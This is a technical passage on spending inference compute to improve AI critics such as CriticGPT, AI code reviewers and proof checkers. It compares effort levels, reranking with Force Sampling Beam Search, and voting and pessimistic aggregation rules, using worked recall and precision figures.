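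We can learn little about finding flaws from the mathematics result, because the judges were given the correct answer, while a critic without one has to do the mathematics itself. For short verdicts, the judges were also told to look only at the final answer, so they only had to compare two results.

### Recall and false alarms at three effort settings

Testing whether longer thinking improves a critic or only makes it stricter requires measuring both missed flaws and false alarms at each thinking level. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures both on 90 code changes that AI agents wrote for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong.

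Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change once at each effort level: low, medium and high. They could run code and write their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the tests that determined the labels. The table also shows the precision each setting would have if one change in six were wrong, about the rate among the benchmark's passing Django changes.

| Model | Effort | Median thinking tokens | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
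|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | low | 216 | 33% | 6% | 53% |
| Opus | medium | 598 | 53% | 6% | 65% |
| Opus | high | 1,068 | 55% | 6% | 66% |
| Sonnet | low | 303 | 35% | 6% | 55% |
| Sonnet | medium | 373 | 40% | 9% | 48% |
| Sonnet | high | 699 | 51% | 9% | 54% |
| Haiku | low | 756 | 22% | 6% | 43% |
| Haiku | medium | 1,269 | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Haiku | high | 4,063 | 49% | 11% | 46% |

Opus gained 20 points of recall between low and medium effort without raising more false alarms, so its precision rose too. Part of the problem at low effort was that it skipped thinking in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved the code in all 18, including six wrong changes.

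Opus's improvement then levelled off. Moving it from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong change it caught, while moving from medium to high cost $2.30. Sonnet and Haiku kept improving up to high effort. However, Haiku rejected more of the 35 correct changes at medium effort (7) than at low (2) or high (4). Some of those 7 rejections may be formatting failures, because the researchers counted an unreadable verdict as a rejection and Haiku produced three unreadable verdicts at medium effort.

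The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the test has few correct changes. Two false alarms out of 35 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 19%, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed.

A more serious doubt is whether the labels are right. For 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, a language model judged that the stronger tests check behaviour the original bug report may not require. These 32 account for 7 of the 12 additional wrong changes that Opus caught at high effort compared with low. If those 7 were acceptable, rejecting them was a false alarm and the reviewer had partly become stricter. Without the 32 disputed changes, the difference between low and high effort is no longer statistically clear for any of the models, though only 23 wrong changes remain.

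The reviewers' stated reasons also suggest that they were not just objecting more often. In most rejections of wrong changes, the reviewer named the defect that the stronger test checks, and higher effort led to more of these rejections. Language models also judged whether the reviewer had named that defect, and no person validated their judgments. Two of the three authors also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to check every code change.

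On balance, moderately longer thinking improves a capable critic rather than just moving it along the trade-off between recall and false alarms. It raises recall with little or no increase in false alarms when the critic would otherwise skip necessary checks, and it can reduce false alarms when the flaws are already easy to find. The evidence is weaker for small models, whose false alarms can rise before they fall. The useful amount of thinking varies between models, so a developer has to measure both recall and false alarms at each setting.

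## Sampling many critiques and reranking them

A developer can also spend inference compute on many critiques of the same answer and show only the best one. This requires a way to score critiques. Saunders and colleagues had the critic score its own. Their model also learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a critique was valid and helpful, and a critique's score was

Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No))

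Summaries improved more when the model revised them using a critique chosen this way from several than when it revised them without a critique. Small models' summaries did not improve with either kind of revision.

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human comparisons of critiques. They used it first to train the critic and then to search among the critiques that the critic generated.

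### Planted bugs and a learned reward

Most of the training data came from code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. In the paper's example, a function should return a list of *n* empty lists. ChatGPT's code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates *n* separate lists. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, whose result still looks right when printed but repeats a single list *n* times, so adding an item to one adds it to all.

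The contractor described the bug in a review comment, then ranked this comment against three model-written critiques of the altered code. At least one critique in each comparison therefore described a real bug. Contractors usually rated their own comments higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful than their own. Contractors had to insert bugs that a critic model missed, and the researchers updated that model twice, so many of the bugs were hard to find even for an early version of CriticGPT.

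The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. The contractors were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, so the model's score combines recall and precision into one number. The reported lengths of the training data imply about 45,000 model-written critiques. The researchers then used Proximal Policy Optimization to train the critic to earn high scores.

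Contractors preferred the trained critic to ChatGPT at every model size tested, and it missed fewer of the inserted bugs. The researchers roughly extrapolate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match it. Training on inserted bugs seems to have been essential. Critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 judged this rather than people. The researchers suspect that raters' disagreements about unaltered code made the reward model worse.

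They also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. A model's classification of code is therefore a poor guide to whether a critique of that code will be useful.

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT found substantially more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that people made fewer comments than the models, followed by people's unfamiliarity with some libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

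### How Force Sampling Beam Search works

A critique by CriticGPT consists of highlights, which are passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. A cautious critic stops after one or two. Sampling it 28 times would mostly produce 28 short critiques, perhaps all about the same obvious problem. Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) makes the critic continue:

1. The program forces the critic to begin a new highlight.
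2. The critic writes four different continuations from that point.
3. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
4. The program forces a further highlight in each of these two and repeats the process, for four rounds in total.

The first round has one starting point and produces four candidates. Each of the other three rounds has two starting points and produces eight. The total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidates.

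The program selects the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is a number that the developer chooses. In this invented example, each of three candidates wins at a different setting:

| Candidate | Highlights | Reward score | Total at modifier 0.1 | Total at 0.2 | Total at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.2 | **1.4** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
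| B | 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | **1.7** | 2.5 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | **2.6** |

The modifier is the largest drop in reward score that the developer will accept for one more highlight. Moving from A to B lowers the score by 0.3 for two extra highlights, or 0.15 each, so B beats A once the modifier exceeds 0.15. Moving from B to C lowers the score by 0.35 per highlight. Some candidates cannot rank first at any modifier. For example, a critique with five highlights and a score of 0.4 would need a modifier above 0.5 to beat B and below 0.2 to beat C.

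This lets a developer change the critic's operating point without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues tested four modifiers, chosen to give critiques at the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the lengths sampled during the search. Unless they state otherwise, their results for CriticGPT use the 50th percentile, which gave four highlights on average.

### What the search gained

On answers with naturally occurring bugs, searching with a higher modifier produced more comprehensive critiques, but they were also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. At the standard setting, CriticGPT was more comprehensive than ChatGPT and made fewer bad complaints.

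Without search, CriticGPT was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues say this is because training had made CriticGPT more conservative and ChatGPT had received more training compute. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall. Adding search recovered much of the recall that CriticGPT had lost by becoming more conservative.

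The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but did not make them very precise. A reward model can only select from the critiques it is given, so it helps to train the critic to write good ones first.

The study does not show which setting is best for producing training data. Finding out would require a separate round of RLHF with human raters at each setting, which the researchers considered too expensive.

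The study's best-known result is that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but OpenAI describes the comparison in two ways. The paper's abstract compares CriticGPT with human reviewers, while OpenAI's announcement compares it with ChatGPT. The detailed results show that both are right:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | First preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
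| CriticGPT against human reviewers | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Human reviewers with CriticGPT against those without | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The paper also says that people preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, but that figure is for inserted bugs. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human and ChatGPT ones by nearly the same margin, which suggests that they considered the human and ChatGPT critiques about equally good. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as the ones given, but all three results would still be above 50%. The results measure which critique people liked better, so they cannot show how many more bugs CriticGPT found.

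### People working with the critic

In another test, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They mostly filtered the comments, keeping them unchanged or deleting them more often than they reworded them or added new ones.

The human-critic teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, and about as comprehensive as the critic's. The teams made fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic, though more than unaided people. At no search setting could a model alone match the teams' comprehensiveness with as few such complaints.

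Despite this improvement, raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human critiques 60.4% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone (62.8%). OpenAI's announcement says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform" those without it 60% of the time, but this figure is the preference rate, not how often they caught more bugs.

The reward model also helped when the study tested CriticGPT, without search, on ChatGPT answers rated "flawless". When the researchers prioritised the answers whose critiques had the highest scores, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones. A team with limited reviewing time could use this ranking to decide which answers people should check first.

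Critiques did not significantly help people judge solutions to difficult competition problems. Contractors received two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run code. The researchers suspect an imbalance in compute, since they had sampled many programs to find a correct one but only one critique for each of the two programs shown. They used an early critic without FSBS, so the experiment does not show whether search would have helped.

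### Choosing one critique before a revision

Reranking can also choose the critique a generator follows. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on video captions in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to write captions, critique them, and score both captions and critiques, using expert critiques and corrections of captions for about 4,000 videos.

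To select a critique, the model writes one caption and *N* critiques of it, scores the critiques, and revises the caption once using the best critique. The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In one, the model revises the caption separately for each critique and picks the best revision. In the other, it writes *N* captions without critiques and picks the best. The table shows BLEU-4 scores, which measure how closely the final captions matched the experts' wording. Compute is measured by the number of captions, critiques and revisions the model writes. This excludes the scoring step, which takes less compute.

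| Method | *N* = 1 | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 16 | Cost at *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best critique, then one revision | 15.2 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 18 |
| One revision per critique, then best revision | 15.5 | 18.5 | 20.1 | 21.0 | 33 |
| Best caption, no critique | 17.1 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 25.1 | 16 |

A single caption scored 17.1, but a caption revised after one unselected critique scored 15.2, so the average critique seems to have made captions worse. Choosing the best of four critiques raised the score to slightly above 17.1, and choosing the best of 16 added another 2.3 points.

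Scoring critiques directly worked about as well as testing them through revisions with similar compute. Sixteen critiques and one revision used 18 units of compute, eight critiques with a revision each used 17, and both scored 20.1. Choosing among captions worked much better than either method, scoring 20.4 with just four captions and no critiques. When a reward model can already score answers well, critiquing and revising may be a poor use of inference compute. Cen and colleagues expect more training on critiques to help.

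In the researchers' tests, BLEU-4 ranked pairs of captions the same way human ratings did 95% of the time. That figure may overstate how reliably BLEU-4 can compare these methods, because the tests included captions that were deliberately wrong in every detail and therefore easy to rank.

### When the highest-scoring complaint is false

Reranking makes a critic more likely to show whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose 2% of a critic's critiques identify a serious bug that the others miss, and the reward model always gives these critiques the highest score. The chance that at least one of *N* independent critiques identifies the bug, and therefore that the reader sees it, is

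1 − 0.98^*N*

This probability is 2% for one critique, 28% for 16 and 43% for 28. If the 2% instead contain a convincing false complaint that the reward model scores above everything else, the same calculation applies. The reader then sees the false complaint 43% of the time with 28 samples, and sampling more critiques raises that chance.

The candidates in FSBS are not independent, which can add to the problem. If a false complaint scores well in the first round, FSBS may keep it and build longer critiques on it. The selection rule also adds the length modifier for every highlight, whether its comment is true or false, so only the reward score can count against a false comment.

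A reward model trained on human ratings can learn to favour false complaints if they convince the raters. In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT reviews a short encryption program and correctly objects that it discards the authentication tag, which would reveal whether someone had altered the message. CriticGPT also claims that the program should import the `pycryptodome` library under its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`. The paper notes that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but doesn't specify which. It is probably the one about the name, since `pycryptodome` uses `Crypto` by default and a separate package uses `Cryptodome`. A rater who did not know the library could easily accept both complaints.

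Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate comments from OpenAI's later code reviewer, but it was still hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on familiar code seemed wrong but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation. Raters can therefore also train a reward model to give low scores to correct comments that are hard to verify.

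Planted bugs solve only part of this problem, because they do not help contractors check complaints about anything else. The reward model is therefore trained on better evidence of whether a critique identifies the planted bug than of whether it also describes bugs that do not exist.

The CriticGPT results could miss some of these errors. People judged the final critiques, so the improvements do not just reflect the reward model's scores. But these raters came from the same pool as those who had trained the reward model. If a certain kind of false complaint convinced both groups, it would get a high reward in training, be selected by the search, and still pass as a real bug when raters evaluated it.

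*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes (2026)* shows that using a poor scorer to choose among complete attempts by AI agents can be worse than choosing at random. Picking one of eight attempts at random gave a success rate of 57.9%. The best scorer raised this to 73.8%, but one trained with a simple regression method lowered it to 45.6%. Reranking critiques with an equally poor scorer would also be worse than picking one at random.

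False critiques can also damage a scoring model during training. Cen and colleagues had a language model add a false detail to each expert critique, or replace a true detail with a false one. When the captioning model was trained on the altered critiques, its accuracy at telling corrected captions from the originals fell from 89.8% to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing a true correction from each critique instead lowered accuracy to 56.6%.

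Even the model trained on accurate critiques judged captions less accurately when it wrote a critique first. Its accuracy averaged about 80%, compared with about 90% when it scored captions immediately. One plausible explanation is that the model sometimes invented a flaw and then relied on it when scoring.

To make their critique scorer more reliable, Cen and colleagues trained it to reject examples of critiques that invented flaws in corrected captions or called flawed captions accurate. However, these examples did not include critiques that mixed true and false complaints about a flawed caption. FSBS has to score many such critiques, because each forced highlight can add a false complaint to a list of true ones.

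### What CriticGPT still lacked

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had been built for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. Trębacz had also devised FSBS, so she was partly judging her own earlier work. The group's later reviewer added reasoning, tool use, access to the whole code repository, and targets for precision and speed.

McAleese and colleagues had acknowledged several of these limits. Their test programs were short, and CriticGPT could not look through other files. They had not studied bugs spread across many lines, and the critic still produced many nitpicks and hallucinated bugs after training and search.

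Sampling more critiques cannot supply missing information. Suppose CriticGPT reports that a function will crash if it receives an empty list, but code in another file ensures that the list is never empty. Neither the 28 candidate critiques nor the reward model's scores can take that code into account. A critic that can open the other file or run the program can find this out with a single check.

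## Combining the verdicts of many independent critiques

Reranking keeps a single critique. A developer who only has to accept or reject an answer can instead combine the verdicts of all the critiques. With the same eight verdicts per answer, one common rule for combining them can catch nearly every flaw while another catches almost none.

### One rejection or a majority

Suppose a single pass by a critic rejects a flawed answer with probability *p* = 0.3 and a sound one with probability *q* = 0.03. The developer runs *n* = 8 passes. Under pessimistic aggregation, the answer fails if any pass finds an error. If the passes are independent,

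recall = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 94%

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n = 1 − 0.97^8 ≈ 22%

A majority vote rejects an answer only if at least five of the eight passes do. For a flawed answer, the chance of exactly *j* rejections is

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* passes out of *n*. Adding this up for *j* = 5 to 8 gives a recall of about 6%. The table also shows the precision of each rule when 10% of answers are flawed.

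| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30% | 3% | 53% | 46% |
| At least 1 of 8 | 94% | 22% | 33% | 86% |
| At least 2 of 8 | 74% | 2% | 79% | 85% |
| At least 3 of 8 | 45% | 0.1% | 97% | 62% |
| At least 5 of 8 | 6% | almost 0% | almost 100% | 11% |

Majority voting amplifies the verdict that a single critique usually gives. If the critic notices a flaw less than half the time, the majority will usually accept the flawed answer.

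Pessimistic aggregation avoids this but makes each rejection less likely to be correct. Among 1,000 answers, 100 of them flawed, a single pass rejects 30 flawed and 27 sound ones. Eight passes together reject 94 flawed and 195 sound ones, so precision, the share of rejections that are correct, falls from 53% to 33%. Balanced F1, which doesn't account for how rare flaws are, still rises from 46% to 86%.

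Most of the false alarms come from answers that only one pass rejects. About 20% of flawed answers and 19% of sound ones get exactly one rejection, so a lone rejection is almost no evidence either way. Requiring two rejections accepts these answers, and the calculated result is higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single pass. This calculation assumes that the passes are independent.

### When the passes share their mistakes

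Eight passes by one model share the same training and cover the same text, so if one pass misses a flaw, the others probably will too. Suppose each pass has a 60% chance of catching each flaw in one half of the set and never catches any in the other half. Each pass then catches 30% of the flaws on average, but eight passes together catch only about 50%, and more passes would never catch the rest.

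False alarms can cluster in the same way. Suppose 5% of sound answers look suspicious, perhaps because they use unusual notation, and each pass rejects these answers 60% of the time but never rejects the others. The average false-alarm rate is still 3%, and eight passes raise it only to 5%.

The table shows what happens under pessimistic aggregation with eight passes when 10% of answers are flawed.

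| Missed flaws | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | independent | 94% | 22% | 33% |
| clustered | independent | 50% | 22% | 20% |
| independent | clustered | 94% | 5% | 68% |
| clustered | clustered | 50% | 5% | 53% |

Clustering limits both the benefit and the harm of extra passes. The worst case is a critic that keeps missing the same real flaws but reports different false ones each time.

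When misses and false alarms both tend to recur on the same answers, a majority vote gives 30% recall and 3% false alarms, the same as a single pass. Requiring two rejections gives almost the same result as requiring one. The single-pass rates are therefore not enough to choose a voting rule, and a developer has to run repeated passes on answers with known labels.

### Checking a proof as a whole and in parts

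Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that pessimistic aggregation suits proof checking. A single pass is unlikely to find an error in a difficult proof, so more passes help. False rejections are rare, they say, because current models usually reason soundly before they point to an error. In a preliminary test on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, performance kept improving with more passes under pessimistic aggregation but stayed almost unchanged under majority voting.

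They tested three variants, which would check a 24-line proof as follows.

| Variant | Checks |
|---|---|
| Simple, 12 passes | the whole proof 12 times |
| Vertical, chunks of up to 6 lines | four chunks of 6 lines, once each |
| Progressive, 3 rounds, chunks of at least 6 lines | the whole proof, then two halves, then four quarters |

The vertical variant has the critic check a proof in chunks. For each chunk, the critic is given the problem and the full proof but must look for errors only in that chunk, which makes it examine passages it might otherwise skim. This variant improved results even though it goes through the proof only once, but it spends as much effort on a proof with an obvious error as on one with a subtle one.

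The progressive variant starts with the whole proof and checks smaller parts only if it has found no error. With *n* rounds, it makes at most 2^n − 1 checks, or seven in this example. A proof with an obvious error usually fails after one check.

The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on the 300 proofs. The single-pass recall follows from the other two figures in its row.

| Method | Recall | Correct proofs accepted | Balanced F1 |
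|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 68% | 92.3% | 0.780 |
| Progressive, up to 7 checks | 84% | 85.7% | 0.849 |

Recall rose by about 17 points, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubled, from 7.7% to 14.3%. If only 10% of proofs were flawed, precision would fall from 49% to 40%. The real drop is probably smaller, because half of the GPT-5-mini rejections the researchers checked by hand were justified.

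The models accepted correct proofs at similar rates, but their recall varied a lot. Weaker models gained more from the progressive variant, but they also rejected more correct proofs with it.

### What the extra passes cost

Huang and colleagues measure cost in equivalent output tokens, which weight input tokens by their lower price.

| Critic | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
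|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | one pass | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | simple, 12 passes | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one pass | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | simple, 12 passes | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.005 |

With GPT-5-mini, the progressive variant used a fifth as many tokens as 12 full passes and scored two points lower. With the weaker Qwen model, it used fewer tokens and scored higher. Part of the saving arises because the variant stops at the first error, so the saving would shrink if most of the proofs were correct.

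These figures also show that the passes are far from independent. If GPT-5-mini's false alarms were independent, 12 passes would wrongly reject 62% of correct proofs, and balanced F1 could not exceed 0.55. The measured score was 0.87, which requires the critic to accept at least 77% of correct proofs. Most of its false alarms must therefore fall on the same few proofs, so pessimistic aggregation does much less harm here than the simple formula predicts.

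The same tokens could instead be used for longer thinking. Huang and colleagues tested this by raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, and report that the simple and progressive variants improved balanced F1 more efficiently than the extra effort did on their test sets. They could not repeat the comparison with Qwen models, which have no adjustable effort setting.

The comparison relies on balanced F1, which understates the harm of extra false alarms when most answers are sound. A team whose answers are mostly sound might prefer longer thinking, which raised Claude Opus's recall on the Django code changes without adding false alarms. It can also combine longer thinking with multiple critiques, as Huang and colleagues did by running their main tests at medium effort on models that allowed it.

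They then used the critic to guide a generator. Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), checked each proof, and revised it whenever a check found an error.

| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 13 | 129,000 |
| Simple, 12 passes | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive, up to 15 checks | 22 | 985,000 |

The progressive variant gained nine points but used nearly eight times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from one problem, where the score rose from 0 to 7. On another problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either method. The five-point difference between the two variants is weak evidence because the researchers ran each one only once and graded the results themselves. They ran each setting three times on 12 harder problems with known answers. The progressive variant was again more efficient, although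 revisions sometimes made correct solutions wrong.

### Why voting helped DeepCritic

Majority voting can improve a critic's verdicts. Yang and colleagues raised DeepCritic's average balanced F1 from 67.1% to 70.5% by taking the most common verdict among eight critiques. The same method raised the score of a reasoning model of the same size from 63.4% to 69.9%.

Simple arithmetic suggests an explanation, since voting should help a critic that catches a flaw more than half the time and hurt one that catches it less often. Results for two other critics provide a test. On MR-GSM8K, a set of solutions to school mathematics questions, a critic counts as catching a flaw only if it names the first wrong step.

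| Critic and test set | Flaws caught, one critique | Flaws caught, vote of eight | Sound solutions accepted, one critique | Sound solutions accepted, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PRM800K | 15.2% | 17.1% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MR-GSM8K | 33.4% | 34.9% | 86.0% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MR-GSM8K | 67.3% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 95.2% |

The average catch rate of a single critique does not explain how much voting helps. On PRM800K, the Qwen model's rate was 15.2%. If each critique had that chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others, five or more of the eight would find it only 0.3% of the time. Yet voting slightly raised the model's catch rate. Voting added only 2.1 points for the reasoning model, even though its single critiques caught 67.3% of flaws.

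Majority voting helps little when a critic's errors cluster on particular flaws. If the critic almost always finds some flaws and almost never finds others, voting corrects its occasional misses on the first group but still misses the second. How many flawed solutions voting catches depends on the share for which the critic's most common verdict is correct, and that share can't be determined from the average catch rate.

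When critiques vote on the location of an error, the correct step can win without a majority because the mistaken votes may be split. Suppose the first error in a solution is in step 4. If three critiques name step 4, two name step 5, one names step 2 and two find nothing wrong, step 4 wins with three votes out of eight. In a yes-or-no vote on whether there is a flaw, all the critiques that overlook it give the same answer, so five of them would outvote three that catch it.

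DeepCritic's gain from voting is compatible with the lack of improvement on IMO-GradingBench because voting helps a critic that finds the right step often but inconsistently, and does little for one that usually overlooks the flaw. The size of DeepCritic's gain is uncertain because Yang and colleagues sampled the eight critiques with more randomness than the single critique used for comparison.

### Adding up scores and dropping the worst critiques

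Some critics score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter critic for many kinds of question. It writes its own criteria for judging the answers, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. With *k* critiques, the total for answer *i* is

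S*_i = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k

and the answer with the highest total wins. The researchers shuffle the answers before each critique so that their order does not favour one of them. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions. A single critique can give only ten different scores, while eight critiques can give any total from 8 to 80.

Unlike a vote, the total reflects how much better one answer is. In this invented example, more critiques prefer answer A, but answer B has the higher total.

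| Critique | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 30 |

The total gives the right result if critique 3 found a serious flaw in A that the others missed. If critique 3 invented the flaw, one bad critique has outweighed the others.

To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a critique's scores favour the right answer. It rates all the critiques, and the program adds up the scores from only the highest-rated half. If the filter dropped critiques 1 and 3 in the example, A would win by 16 to 14. This filter resembles meta-verification but gives each critique only a number, without explaining what is wrong with it.

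The table shows the overall score on four benchmarks that test whether a critic prefers the better answer.

| Critiques sampled | All scores added | Better half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Eight critiques with the filter scored higher than 32 without it. With 32 critiques, keeping only the best one, as in reranking, gave 71.5, slightly better than adding up all 32. Adding up the best eight gave 72.7, and adding up the best 16 gave 72.8.

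The gains look smaller against a stronger baseline. The score of 67.9 is for a single critique sampled with some randomness. When the model always chose the most likely next token, a single critique scored 69.9. Adding up 32 critiques gained only 1.1 points over that score, and the filter added another 1.8.

DeepSeek-GRM was also weaker on questions with verifiable answers. On one benchmark of such questions, it scored 63.2 even with 32 critiques and the filter. A reward model that the researchers built from the same base model to output only a score reached 66.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-GRM needs stronger reasoning to check such answers thoroughly.

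Adding critics' scores works well for comparing two answers because a critic that scores both too low by the same amount does not change which one wins. When critics judge whether a single answer is good enough, scoring too low can cause a good answer to be rejected.

### Tracing recall against precision

A developer can adjust a pessimistic critic by changing the number of runs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, released in May 2026, the researchers use this to compare two critics over a range of operating points. One critic reads a whole proof and marks the wrong steps. The other first rewrites the proof in a more structured form:

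1. A model divides the proof into modules. Each states its premises and conclusion and gives its own proof in ordinary language.
2. The model checks each module separately and assumes that the results it cites from other modules are correct.
3. In a further call, the model reviews the reported errors and decides which steps of the original proof are wrong.

The aim is to get some of the benefits of formal languages such as Lean, in which a program can check every step, without translating the mathematics into code. In one proof, an early proposition shows that a set cannot contain both a number *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treats this as showing that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. This error is easy to miss in a long proof, but the module for the lemma places the two claims close together, and the critic caught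 the error.

The researchers run each critic *k* times and count a step as wrong if any run marks it wrong. As with adding complaints to a critique, more runs can never lower recall, but they tend to lower precision. Plotting precision against recall for each *k* gives a curve for each critic. If one critic's curve lies above the other's, it has higher precision at the same recall, and the difference cannot come from one critic being stricter.

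The structured critic and the baseline each ran GPT-5.4 mini up to eight times on the competition proofs in *Hard2Verify*. They found a similar share of the wrong steps, reaching about 90%, but with eight runs the structured critic marked 28% fewer sound steps as wrong. Its advantage was less clear for verdicts on whole proofs, where it caught many more flawed proofs than the baseline but did not always have higher precision.

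The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected 109 errors in all. The structured critic again had the better curve, although both critics missed about 40% of the errors even after eight runs. Both critics also reported several errors per paper that the authors had not mentioned. Some of these may be real, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

Extra runs of a critic can add very little when they share mistakes, as a small test on research-level proofs written by AI systems shows. The test used 24 errors that expert referees had identified in 16 proofs, and it compared a baseline critic with a structured one, both using GPT-5.5 at high effort. The baseline found 54% of the errors in one run. If its runs were independent, a second would have raised this to 79%, but recall stayed almost flat as the researchers added runs. The structured critic found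 66% in one run and 71% with more runs, an increase of about one error. Its runs all used the same rewritten proof, so any mistake in the rewriting could affect every run.

These comparisons give each method the same number of runs, but the runs use different amounts of compute. In the *Hard2Verify* test, a baseline run is a single call. The structured critic divides a proof into about ten modules on average, so a run takes around 12 calls, plus the calls that check the rewriting. Eight runs take about 100 calls or more, compared with eight for the baseline. More baseline runs might narrow the difference on the competition proofs, though the flat result on research proofs suggests they would not always help.

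Two other tests on *Hard2Verify* show that more calls alone do not explain the advantage. When the critic judged each original step in a separate call, it needed about 56 calls per solution to match the recall the baseline reached in one, although its precision was higher. Without the final review, the structured critic accepted every reported error and did worse than the baseline. Pessimistic aggregation keeps every false complaint, so each run must remove them before the results are combined.

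### Searching for a proof that passes 64 checks

Shao and colleagues used the strictest version of pessimistic aggregation to find proofs for competition problems. Their model, DeepSeekMath-V2, writes the proofs and also checks them:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and makes 64 independent critiques of each.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of these with eight of its critiques, preferring those that report a problem, and the model writes a revised proof for each pair.
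4. The revised proofs join the pool, and the process repeats for up to 16 rounds.

The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Experts then grade the highest-scoring proof.

| Competition | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score is well above that year's best human score of 90 out of 120.

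Shao and colleagues do not state how much compute their search uses, but their settings allow a rough estimate. The first 64 proofs, with 64 critiques each, take 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,160 calls, consistent with Huang and colleagues' estimate that such a search needs at least thousands of calls per problem. Each later round produces 512 revised proofs. If each of those also gets 64 critiques, a round takes 33,280 calls, and a problem that uses all 16 rounds takes more than half a million.

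A rule this strict would be usable for judging a single proof only if false alarms were extremely rare. The table shows how often a proof would pass if the checks were independent.

| Chance that one check rejects the proof | Chance of passing all 64 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 3% | 14% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 30% | about 1 in 8 billion |

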